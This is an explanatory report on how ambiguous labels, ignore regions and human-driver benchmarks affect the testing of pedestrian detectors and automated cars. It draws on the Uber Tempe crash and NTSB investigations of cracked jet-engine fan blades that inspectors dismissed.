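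The detector trained without the ambiguous people had higher precision, meaning that a larger share of its detections were real pedestrians. Its recall (sensitivity) was slightly lower. Its average miss rate was lower on most test groups, but it did worse on people who were 40 to 80 per cent hidden.

The reason is that the higher the ambiguity score, the larger the proportion of people whom the original annotators had tagged as heavily hidden. Pruning by ambiguity therefore removed many of the examples from which a detector could learn to recognise heavily hidden people, such as someone whose head shows above a car bonnet.

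Braun and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect can be. They trained the same type of detector with and without people who were 40 to 80 per cent hidden:

| Training examples | Miss rate, mostly visible people | Miss rate, people 40–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% hidden | 7.4% | 50.8% |
| Up to 80% hidden | 7.9% | 34.2% |

Leaving out the hidden people improved the first result by half a percentage point and worsened the second by more than 16.

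Schwirten and colleagues still recommend pruning, because it saves training time and annotation costs and reduces false alarms. They advise developers to inspect data before removing it and to compensate for any group that becomes too rare. This advice is reasonable for training data, as long as the test still includes the hidden people and can show what the detector has lost.

### Deleting contested people from the test

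Both detectors scored better when the researchers removed the ambiguous people from the test set. Neither detector had changed.

*Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a detector that missed 27 per cent of largely hidden pedestrians and 3 per cent of visible ones. In a test with 800 visible people and 200 largely hidden ones, it would miss 24 + 54 = 78 people, or 7.8 per cent. If the developer deleted half of the hidden people from the test because annotators disagreed about them, the detector would miss 24 + 27 = 51 of the remaining 900, or 5.7 per cent. The car would be no safer, and the measured miss rate would fall further if the deleted people were the hardest to detect.

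The pedestrians that annotators disagree on are often the people a car most needs to detect, such as a child about to step out from behind a parked van. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors perform worse when a low, wide obstacle such as a vehicle hides a person's lower body, and that they are more likely to miss people seen from the side, many of whom are crossing the road.

Common test sets leave out many partly hidden people even without an ambiguity score. The standard "reasonable" subset of CityPersons includes only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can exclude someone standing directly in front of the car. One detector in the paper had a miss rate of 8.7 per cent on the reasonable subset and 32.6 per cent on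 people less than 65 per cent visible.

Feifel and colleagues propose grouping people by what hides them and, if they are clearly visible, by distance. They calculate that a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour needs about 22 metres to stop, so they report separately on clearly visible people who appear to be closer than that. Hidden people could also be grouped by distance, since a person's distance from the car matters more to safety than whether annotators agree.

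A developer can report results for contested cases separately, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend for chest X-rays. If nobody can tell whether a smudge is a person, a detector that ignores it has not clearly made a mistake. That is a fair argument for deleting some contested cases, but separate reporting also avoids penalizing the detector unfairly.

### Ignore regions

If a pedestrian's box is deleted from the labels, the person is still in the image, and a detector that finds the person may be scored as making a false alarm. Many datasets prevent this with ignore regions, parts of an image that don't affect the score.

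In EuroCity Persons, annotators draw an ignore region around a person less than 20 pixels tall, an object they aren't sure about, or a group they can't separate into individuals. Missing a person there isn't counted as an error, nor is a detection that falls mostly inside the region. Developers can also exclude these regions from the background examples used in training, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat people in them as background. When Braun and colleagues didn't exclude them, the miss rate rose from 9.4 to 10.9 per cent.

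The daytime images have about 75,500 ignore regions, compared with 183,200 labelled pedestrians. Some reasons for ignoring a region are riskier than others. By Feifel and colleagues' figures, a person 20 pixels tall on a similar camera would be roughly 200 metres away, but an object that annotators aren't sure about could be much closer.

Braun and colleagues' scoring also ignores people who are sitting or lying down, even if annotators identified them confidently. It would therefore not penalize a detector for missing someone who had fallen in the road.

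Datasets also differ in how they treat fake people. *CityPersons* (2017) puts posters, statues, mannequins and reflections in ignore regions, so a detector can mistake a poster for a person without penalty. Braun and colleagues label posters and reflections separately and count detections of them as false alarms.

An ignore region makes scoring fairer but places no requirement on the software. A stricter specification could require the software to report a possible person wherever annotators had serious doubts.

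### Missed labels and real ambiguity in KITTI

Some labels are simply wrong. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, an older dataset widely used to test driving software. Three of the six authors work for Quality Match. The main comparison covered 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels.

1. Annotators searched each image for people and drew boxes around them. The researchers used two search methods, each with three annotators, and combined the results.
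2. Eleven annotators said whether each box contained a real human, and eleven said what the person was doing. Both questions allowed "can't solve" as an answer. If the answers differed widely, the researchers collected eleven more for each question.
3. The researchers multiplied the share who saw a human by the share who said the person was walking, running or standing. If 10 of 11 saw a human and 8 of 11 thought the person was standing, the result was 0.91 × 0.73, or about 0.66.

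Under the researchers' strict settings, a box needed a result of at least 0.8, had to be at least 25 pixels tall, and had to lie mostly outside KITTI's "don't care" areas, its version of ignore regions. They found 206 such pedestrians with a missing or inaccurate original label. They divided 206 by the sum of 206 and the 896 original labels, and reported 18 per cent.

No original box touched 97 of the 206. The other 109 overlapped an original box but fitted it poorly. Some of these were people the original annotators had missed next to someone they had labelled. Others may not have been errors, because the new annotators had no instructions on whether to include the hidden parts of a body. A box around a whole person and a box around only the visible head and shoulders can both be correct, yet overlap very little.

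The crowd could not settle every case. Lowering the required result from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the number of pedestrians with no original box from 97 to 228. In the 131 extra cases, the crowd leaned towards "pedestrian" but did not firmly agree. Disagreement was greatest over distant people, poor lighting and crowded scenes. Leaving out one of the 97 was probably a slip, but an annotator who left out one of the 131 might just have judged a doubtful case differently. The reported error rate was 49 per cent with the loosest settings, which also included tiny figures and the "don't care" areas.

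Careless rechecking can make labels worse. The cheapest method asked eleven people only whether the object was a pedestrian, and it introduced several hundred new errors. Asking separately whether the object is human and what the person is doing also helps show why annotators disagree. The disagreement comes from the class boundary if everyone sees a human but half say "riding", and from the image if half can't tell whether the object is human.

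In a follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled seven classes of object in all 7,481 KITTI training images. Experts who searched a sample of 600 images found that the original labels missed 41.5 per cent of all visible objects, including those in "don't care" areas. The new labels still missed 11.6 per cent.

The new labels also changed which detector scored best. RT-DETR, fine-tuned for this dataset, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on a 100-point accuracy scale. Grounding DINO, a more general detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of the detections previously counted as false alarms were real objects missing from the original labels. This comparison used only labels with a result of at least 0.8, so ambiguity doesn't explain the reversal. RT-DETR had probably learned to skip the same kinds of object that the original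 annotators skipped, much as the students in the knee X-ray experiment learned to guess a public collection's labels.

### What later frames and other sensors can settle

Schwirten and colleagues say of one example image that nobody can be certain from it alone whether it shows a person, but that tracking the figure through a sequence of images might settle it. The EuroCity Persons camera recorded 20 frames a second, but the dataset keeps only every 80th frame, or one every four seconds. A car at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 33 metres in that time. The omitted frames might show a smudge becoming a recognisable person as the car approaches, or someone walking out from behind a van.

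Other sensors and maps can help annotators decide whether a figure is a real person. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can show that the person on a poster is flat. An infrared camera can often distinguish a warm body from a mannequin. A map built from repeated drives can show that a figure stands in exactly the same place every day and is probably a statue.

This evidence can establish that a person was there, but not that the person was visible in the original image, as with cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram. A fair test of the detector would record whether a person was present and how much of the person appeared in the image. A test of the whole car could still require it to slow down near a parked van that might hide someone.

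More evidence doesn't remove the need for definitions. Later frames may show a person with a scooter pushing off and riding away, but annotators still need a rule for whether that person was a pedestrian a second earlier.

Software can also examine the same image more closely. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a system that works out where an unseen object would change the car's plan and checks those places again. The system found 24 to 45 per cent of the pedestrians and cyclists that the first pass had missed. A test that deleted those people as too hard to label could not have measured this improvement.

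## Driving: using human drivers to define what a car must see

A car maker can specify what its software must detect without settling every disputed pedestrian label. It can measure what people see, or how soon a careful driver would brake, and require the software to do at least as well.

### Images that people can still read

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to damaged images in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their rule is that if a change to an image, such as frost or blur, doesn't affect people's decisions about it, the change shouldn't affect the machine's decisions either. To test a machine against this rule, they had to find out how much change people tolerate.

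Hu and colleagues measured how much an image had changed using visual information fidelity, a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information remains in the altered copy. Image editor settings are a poor measure of change because the same increase in brightness can make a car easier to spot in a dark photograph but hide it in a pale one.

visual change = 1 − visual information fidelity

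The result ranges from 0 (no loss) to 1 (nothing useful left). It is also 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the picture.

About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car. The researchers had altered the photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. They used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs for each type of change, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

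The researchers then sorted the altered photographs by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. With frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those for the originals up to 0.91. These limits go into two requirements for the machine:

- **Correctness-preservation:** with frost up to 0.84, the machine must be right at least as often as it is on the original photographs.
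- **Prediction-preservation:** with frost up to 0.91, the machine must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the frost is barely noticeable.

A developer can check prediction-preservation without labels for the test images, so the check is usable even where annotators disagree. But a machine also meets the requirement if it classifies a distant pedestrian as a lamp post both in clear weather and in frost.

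### Why all 13 models failed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image-recognition models, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but frosting the photographs reduced some models' accuracy only slightly. ResNet-50, a widely used model, correctly classified 99.6 per cent of the original photographs and 99.1 per cent of the frosted ones. The best model's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Three of the six models tested on the same frosted photographs gave the same answers as before slightly more often than required.

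The statistical test was almost impossible to pass. It required 95 per cent confidence that a model did no worse on altered images, so a model that was truly unaffected would pass only about one time in twenty. ResNet-50 would have needed to score a percentage point higher on noisy photographs than on clean ones, which was impossible because it already got 99.5 per cent of the clean ones right. A fairer test would allow a small margin fixed in advance, like the one regulators accepted when they compared a liver biopsy tool with individual pathologists.

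The test is more lenient on people. The human limit is the point at which the experiment could detect a drop in performance, so a larger experiment would probably detect smaller drops and set lower limits. The limits also depend on the images. For frost on CIFAR-10, a set of very small, blurry images, the accuracy limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84.

Correctness-preservation compares the machine's performance with its own performance on clear images. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time in any weather would do better on this measure than ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 99.6 to 99.1 per cent. A usable specification would therefore also need a minimum accuracy on clear images.

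### Later comparisons with people

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 14 types of image change, 16 object categories and 7,718 participants. It compared people and models directly over the whole range of damage, from an untouched image to one with nothing left to see. A score of 1 on its main measure means that a model is at least as accurate as people at every level of damage.

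No model reached 1 for accuracy, and the gap was widest for blur. Retraining a standard ResNet-50 on altered images raised its score for frost from 0.52 to 0.69. But with one common kind of noise, the three best models outperformed people once the visual change passed 0.85. Beyond that point, a limit based on human performance would require little or nothing of a machine, although the machine can still recognise some objects that people can't.

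More recent models have done better. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people in a laboratory on deliberately strange distortions, such as a photograph rebuilt as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Participants saw each image for two and a half seconds and earned a bonus for doing well. The best models matched or beat the best participants. The distortions differed from Shen and colleagues', so the two results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that matching a person is becoming an easy target for some tasks.

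All three experiments used single photographs, mostly of one main object. A driver, however, watches a scene develop and has to decide both what is there and when to brake.

### When a cut-in counts as perceived

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 people who work on driving software. One said annotators were confused about which lane a car is in while it is changing lanes. International vehicle rules avoid this confusion by using distances and times.

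*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorway-type roads, at up to 130 kilometres an hour. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The regulation forbids these systems to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex gives two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable.

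The simpler model has fixed values for a cut-in, in which a car from the next lane moves in front:

| Part of the model | Value |
|---|---|
| Normal drift from the centre of the lane, which the driver ignores | 0.375 m |
| Time to recognise the risk once the other car drifts further | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Time for braking to reach full strength | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |
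| Longest time to collision that counts as dangerous | 2 s |

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour and a car in the next lane at 72, so the gap closes by 10 metres every second. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars are 1.8 metres wide. The slower car is 25 metres ahead when it starts to move sideways at 1 metre a second. The table shows what the model driver would do in the automated car's place.

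| Time | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The slower car leaves the centre of its lane | 25.0 m |
| 0.375 s | It passes the limit of normal drift | 21.3 m |
| 0.775 s | The cut-in counts as perceived | 17.3 m |
| 1.525 s | Braking starts | 9.8 m |
| 2.125 s | Braking reaches full strength | 4.2 m |
| 3.14 s | The two cars are travelling at the same speed | 0.3 m |

The model driver perceives the cut-in while the slower car is still just inside its own lane and avoids the collision by 30 centimetres. If the slower car had started 20 metres ahead, the model driver would have hit it, and the collision would count as unpreventable.

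The main text of the regulation has its own formula for cut-ins, measured from the moment the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than the closing speed divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. In this example, the threshold is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds. It corresponds to a starting gap of about 23.3 metres, close to the 24.7 metres the model driver needs.

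The formula applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment. The slower car in the example takes 1.15 seconds to reach that point. If it swerved at 2 metres a second, it would take less than 0.6 seconds, so the formula would not require the automated car to avoid it.

### Two careful drivers who disagree

The regulation's other model driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, at up to 4 m/s², or up to 6 m/s² if a collision is close. Because this model has no zone of normal drift, the driver in the example would see the risk as soon as the slower car began to move sideways. The driver would start braking 0.75 seconds later, in about half the time the simpler model takes.

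In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared both models with human drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded the driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers, removed each driver's reaction, and simulated what the models would have done.

| | Simpler model | Anticipating model |
|---|---|---|
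| Cases in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The human drivers had avoided a collision in all 38 cases, 24 of which would have ended in one if they had done nothing. The simpler model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its delays stay the same however urgent the situation is. The anticipating model sometimes reacted to movements that most drivers would ignore, and in one case it braked for a car two lanes away.

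Olleja and colleagues left out events in which the human driver crashed, which favours the humans, but only three of the 685 original events were crashes. They also left out distracted drivers. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the sample was probably no more careful than average. If so, a careful driver should have reacted earlier than these people did, which makes the simpler model's delays look worse.

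An automated car could therefore match the regulation's simpler driver model and still crash where ordinary motorists did not. The anticipating model may be too strict, classing a collision as preventable only because it had already slowed down for a movement that a competent driver would reasonably have ignored.

### "Careful and competent" in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase. The government must write safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because accident statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But the Act gives no reaction times or distances, so it doesn't settle which of the UN's two model drivers is closer to what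 Parliament meant.

The newest international rules also do not set a single number. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of checking that vehicles meet them. The rules consist of a UN regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a parallel global technical regulation.

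Both use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires simulations, track tests, road tests and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no single pass mark for performance.

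This is reasonable for city streets, where no short list of distances could cover every situation. But it leaves each manufacturer to propose what its cars must perceive and when, and each authority to judge whether that is enough. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

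### Dummies whose position is known

On a test track, testers tow or drive a dummy into the car's path, so they know what is there, where it is and how fast it is moving without anyone having to label it. The car passes if it stops in time or, in some tests, slows down enough.

The dummies are standardised so that different laboratories run the same test. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance*, a test protocol from the organisation that rates the safety of new cars in Europe, specifies an artificial car built to an international standard and an adult pedestrian dummy with moving limbs. Tests of automatic emergency braking use similar targets. This kind of test suits the requirement in Regulation 157 that an automated car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in front of it in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres an hour.

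Testers can also stage the cases that annotators find hardest. If a child dummy moves out from behind a parked van, the testers can calculate when its head comes into view, so they don't need to ask annotators whether a dark smudge in a photograph is a person.

A track test covers only a few situations, and a developer who knows them can tune the software to pass. The test also uses a dummy in place of a person, and a car with an infrared camera might correctly detect that the dummy is not alive. If the car then hit the dummy, it would fail the test, and it should, because software that drives into anything it classifies as a mannequin may one day misclassify a person. To pass, the car must avoid the object, whatever label the software gives it.

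### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

The last column below, calculated from the speeds in the report, shows how hard the car would have had to brake from each moment to stop just before reaching her. Gentle braking is about 2 m/s², and an emergency stop on a dry road is about 8 m/s².

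| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted movement | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 1.9 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.4 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | 6.9 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path | 8.4 m/s² |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

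When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for another second. Uber had built in this delay because the system raised false alarms, and relied on the operator in the driving seat to step in. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and also criticised Uber's handling of safety.

Annotators might well have disagreed about whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, but the right response didn't depend on the answer. All the labels described something solid, and the woman's successive positions showed that she was moving into the car's path. Slowing gently while the label was uncertain would have had little downside if the object had turned out to be harmless. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In the company's simulation,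 the revised system began braking about four seconds before the point of impact.

The case also shows why scores for single images can mislead. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging perception by the patterns of error that lead to a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this method to a stopped car ahead. In its example, the tracking software drops the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a collision. Suppose two detectors each miss the stopped car in 14 of 100 images. They have the same miss rate, but the one that misses 14 in a row causes a crash, while the tracking software can bridge the gaps if the other's misses are scattered.

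### When the machine can do better than a driver

A standard based on human drivers can be too lenient for a machine that reacts faster or has better sensors. In the cut-in example, the collision counted as unpreventable if the slower car started 20 metres ahead. But an automated car that began braking 0.2 seconds, rather than 1.15 seconds, after the slower car passed the limit of normal drift would avoid the collision with almost 5 metres to spare.

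The annex to Regulation 157 acknowledges that the automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable "by human standards", and the regulation's general requirements oblige the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The human model is therefore best treated as a minimum. The general duty is stricter but harder to enforce, because an authority would have to show what the particular car involved could have done.

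At night, a driver may not see a pedestrian in dark clothes until the headlights reach them, while radar and lidar don't depend on visible light. In Tempe, radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. If a specification had required the car to detect her only once a human driver could see her, it would have lost part of that advantage.

The machine's sensors can also be worse than a driver's eyes, such as when dirt covers a camera but the windscreen is clean. In such cases it makes more sense to tie the car's behaviour to what it can detect. Regulation 157, for example, requires the manufacturer to base the car's maximum speed on how far ahead its sensors can reliably recognise a target.

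*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to pedestrian detection, with a system meant to fall back to a more limited mode as the image gets worse. According to the paper, another sensor can check a detection, but nothing flags a pedestrian the system has missed. Poor image quality from a dirty camera may therefore require a car to slow down even when it has detected nobody in the road.

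## Jet engine fan blades: two cracks that inspectors judged harmless

If an inspector mistakes a crack in an engine part for something harmless, the part may fly for years before it breaks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two such breaks, on United Airlines Boeing 777s in 2018 and 2021. Each break provided a label, confirmed by follow-up, for images that inspectors had read years earlier.

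The two aircraft had the same type of Pratt & Whitney engine. The fan at the front has 22 titanium blades, each about a metre long and weighing up to 16 kilograms. The blades are hollow to save weight, so a crack can start on an inside wall, where nobody can see it.

### How sound makes a crack show up as heat

Pratt & Whitney developed thermal acoustic imaging around 2005 to find these hidden cracks. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2022), on a similar failure at Japan Airlines, describes the method along with the two NTSB reports.

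1. Technicians coat the blade with paint that conducts and radiates heat, then attach devices to its root that vibrate the whole blade with sound.
2. If the blade has a crack, the two faces of the crack rub together, and the friction warms the metal.
3. The heat spreads to the surface, where an infrared camera records it in 33 frames for each side of the blade.
4. Software processes the frames and highlights any that seem to contain a mark. An inspector decides what the mark means.

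Many marks are harmless. Loose paint or grit inside the blade can cause one, and neither is a reason to scrap the blade. The inspection room in Connecticut also caused false marks. Afternoon sun through the large windows produced ghost images, and in summer the cameras picked up the body heat of workers who came in for the air conditioning.

An inspector who was unsure could have the blade repainted and scanned again, or send it to an engineer, who could try ultrasound or X-rays.

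### United 1175: two marks put down to paint

On 13 February 2018, United flight 1175 was approaching Honolulu when a blade in its right engine broke off near the base. The crew shut down the engine and landed with nobody hurt.

According to the NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report*, inspectors had scanned the blade twice. The March 2010 image had a small mark where the crack began, and the July 2015 image had a larger mark in the same area. Inspectors attributed both marks to the paint. The 2015 record includes the note "paint", and the blade flew another 1,464 times after that inspection.

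The two images together were stronger evidence than either alone. There is no obvious reason for a paint fault to reappear in the same place five years later, or to grow. The NTSB doesn't report whether the second inspector looked at the first image.

That inspector had worked for Pratt & Whitney for 34 years and was a lead inspector, but had little training in this particular method. The table compares it with two established ones. (Eddy current testing uses magnetic fields to find flaws in metal.)

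| Method | Training | Practical experience required |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal acoustic imaging | About 40 hours, on the job | None specified |
| Eddy current | 40 hours in a classroom | 1,200 hours |
| Ultrasound | 40 hours in a classroom | 1,600 hours |

A colleague on the other shift, who had learned the method from the engineers who developed it, gave the 40 hours of training. Pratt & Whitney once offered a course, but kept both inspectors out of it so they could work through a backlog of blades.

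The company had no formal training programme for the method because it classified it as a "new and emerging technology", and industry practice does not require such a programme for those. It still used that classification in 2018, after 13 years of inspecting more than 9,000 blades with the method. The NTSB named the classification as the probable cause of the failure, because it led to an untrained inspector misjudging the mark.

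### Inspectors who never learned the answer

The inspector also told investigators that the engineers never reported back on rejected blades. The company scrapped a rejected blade if it was cracked and returned it to the overhaul process if the mark was a false alarm. The NTSB listed the lack of feedback to the inspector as a contributing cause.

Inspectors need to learn which blades were actually cracked to set a sensible threshold. An inspector may be too cautious if nearly all the blades they reject turn out to be sound, but if nearly all are cracked, they should worry about the doubtful ones they passed. Without this feedback, an inspector can look at thousands of marks and get no better at telling cracks from harmless marks.

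Even so, the inspectors would probably have learned only a limited amount from reports from the engineers. By the time ultrasonic inspections began in 2021, thermal imaging had found only seven confirmed cracks in these blades, or about one every two years. Most of the feedback would have been about false alarms, which could have made the inspectors more willing to dismiss a faint mark. It would also have covered only the blades they rejected. An inspector who passes a cracked blade may find out only when it breaks, so inspectors also need practice on blades with known cracks.

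### United 328: the marks that software found

After the 2018 failure, Pratt & Whitney reviewed the inspection records of all 9,606 blades it had scanned. It removed about 300 from service, according to Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure*. The reviewers passed a blade in another United 777 after looking at its 2016 scan.

That blade broke on 20 February 2021, about five minutes after United flight 328 left Denver for Honolulu. The engine caught fire, and pieces of its housing fell over about 40 acres of Broomfield, Colorado, including a public park. The aircraft landed safely, and nobody was hurt in the air or on the ground.

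The Associated Press' *A United Airlines jet engine that rained parts on Denver suburbs* (2023) reported that software had found two marks in the 2016 scan and that an inspector had dismissed them. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* confirms this. The marks were faint and very close to where the crack began. The inspector classed them as "extraneous" and thought they probably came from noise in the camera's sensor or loose grit inside the blade.

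The procedure at the time called for a second scan with fresh paint or a team review when inspectors found marks like these. The NTSB found no evidence that either took place.

The investigators could also estimate how large the crack had been when the inspector looked at it. A growing fatigue crack can leave a fine ridge in the metal on each flight, so counting the ridges gives its approximate age. This crack took about 3,150 flights to deepen from 1.6 to 5.1 millimetres. The last scan was 2,979 flights before the blade broke, so the crack was probably at least 1.6 millimetres deep by then. A breast cancer diagnosed eighteen months after a clear mammogram carries no similar record of its size on the day of the screening.

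### A second opinion on the same image

The 2018 reviewers had good reason to be suspicious, because a blade of the same type had just broken after inspectors dismissed a mark. They still accepted the 2016 interpretation of this blade, repeating the original error. Re-reading the records did lead to the removal of other blades.

An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose 100 cracked blades each produce a faint mark. Twenty of the marks look so much like grit that every inspector dismisses them. The other 80 look suspicious, but each inspector overlooks one in ten of them at random.

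| Check | Cracked blades still in service |
|---|---|
| One inspector | 28 |
| A second inspector re-reads the same images | About 21 |
| Ultrasound instead of a second reading | About 6 |

The second inspector catches most of the marks that the first inspector overlooked, but none of the 20 that look like grit. The last row is based on the assumption that ultrasound finds 80 per cent of cracks, whatever the thermal image looks like.

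The second scan that the rules required would have tested the inspector's explanation better than another look at the first image. Sensor noise should not recur in exactly the same place, and loose grit might have moved, so a mark that reappeared would have been more likely to be a crack. A team review would have helped only if someone had suggested an explanation that the first inspector had not considered, as sometimes happened when panels of radiologists discussed an X-ray.

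But these safeguards depended on the inspector using them. An inspector convinced that a mark is grit has little reason to ask for another scan, especially with a backlog. The Japan Transport Safety Board reports that Pratt & Whitney changed the rule in March 2021. Inspectors can no longer accept a mark in a high-stress area themselves and must refer it to a team. This rule is better because it doesn't rely on the inspector having doubts. It still needs a check that the review happened, such as a system that blocks the blade's release until somebody has recorded the result.

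The case also shows the risk of using inspectors' decisions to train or test an AI. A dataset built from those decisions between 2016 and the accident would have labelled this blade as sound, and the 2018 review would have made the label look more reliable. The software's two marks would have counted as false alarms, and an AI trained on the labels would have learned to ignore similar marks.

### The harmless marks that nobody investigates

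The accidents don't show that the inspectors should have rejected the blades, or that the software was better than they were. Investigators write reports about dismissed marks that turned out to be cracks, but not about those that really were paint or grit.

Suppose 500 blades have faint marks, and three of those marks are cracks. An inspector who passes all 500 is right 497 times, but the three accident reports will describe only the mistakes. An AI trained on labels from those reports would have no examples of harmless marks, and might learn to treat every faint mark as a crack. To know how often the AI raises false alarms, a developer also needs a sample of the marks that inspectors passed, with some independent check of what caused them.

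The inspector in this example would be right more than 99 per cent of the time to say that a mark was probably harmless, but the blade should still be checked again before it returns to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Division Turbofan Engines* (2022) lists a replacement blade at $125,000, so scrapping all 500 would cost $62.5 million. It lists the labour for a thermal scan at $1,870 per engine, or $85 per blade, so scanning all 500 again would take about $42,500 of labour. Stripping and repainting the blades might add to that, but a second scan would still be far cheaper than scrapping them. An inspection system should therefore be able to report "scan again" as well as "cracked" and "sound".

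Hindsight also affects how people read the old images. When Pratt & Whitney re-examined the United 328 scan in 2021, its staff knew that the blade had broken. Radiologists who review the mammograms taken before a cancer diagnosis have the same advantage. The 2018 review better shows what a careful inspector would have concluded without knowing the outcome, and those reviewers passed the blade. The criticism that nobody followed the procedure depends less on hindsight, because the rule already existed in 2016.

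The Japan Airlines failure in December 2020 shows that some cracks leave no mark on a scan for inspectors to interpret. The blade had passed a scan in June 2018, after Pratt & Whitney had revised its procedures and improved the training and the inspection room. Ridges in the metal suggest that the crack was then about 1.4 millimetres deep. But investigators who re-examined the image, knowing where the blade had broken, found no mark at that spot.

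That crack had started in a curved inside corner, where the metal is thicker and less of the heat reaches the surface. Pratt & Whitney later estimated that a scan would find a crack of that depth there only about 35 per cent of the time. The table compares the three blades.

| | United 1175 | Japan Airlines 904 | United 328 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last thermal scan | July 2015 | June 2018 | April 2016 |
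| Flights between that scan and the fracture | 1,464 | 3,633 | 2,979 |
| Mark where the crack began | Yes, and a smaller one in 2010 | No | Two faint marks nearby |
| Inspector's explanation | Paint | None needed | Sensor noise or loose grit |

Training, feedback and a stricter review rule might have kept the two United blades from failing, but the Japan Airlines blade needed another scan later or a different kind of inspection.

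### More frequent scans and a second method

The FAA now requires both. Its 2022 directive sets these maximum intervals:

| Inspection | Area of the blade | Maximum interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal acoustic imaging | Whole blade | 1,000 flights |
| Ultrasound | Lower area, where the United 328 blade cracked | 275 flights |
| Ultrasound | Middle of the blade, on both sides | 550 flights |

An airline must remove any blade that fails an inspection before the aircraft flies again.

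The previous interval for thermal scans was 6,500 flights. The measured part of the United 328 crack's growth took about 3,150 flights, so all of it could have happened between two scans. Under the new intervals, a blade with a crack growing at that rate in the same area would be due for at least three thermal scans and eleven ultrasonic inspections during that growth. The extra thermal scans help most if inspectors compare each image with the last one. Otherwise they could attribute signs of a crack to the paint every time, as they did twice with the United 1175 blade.

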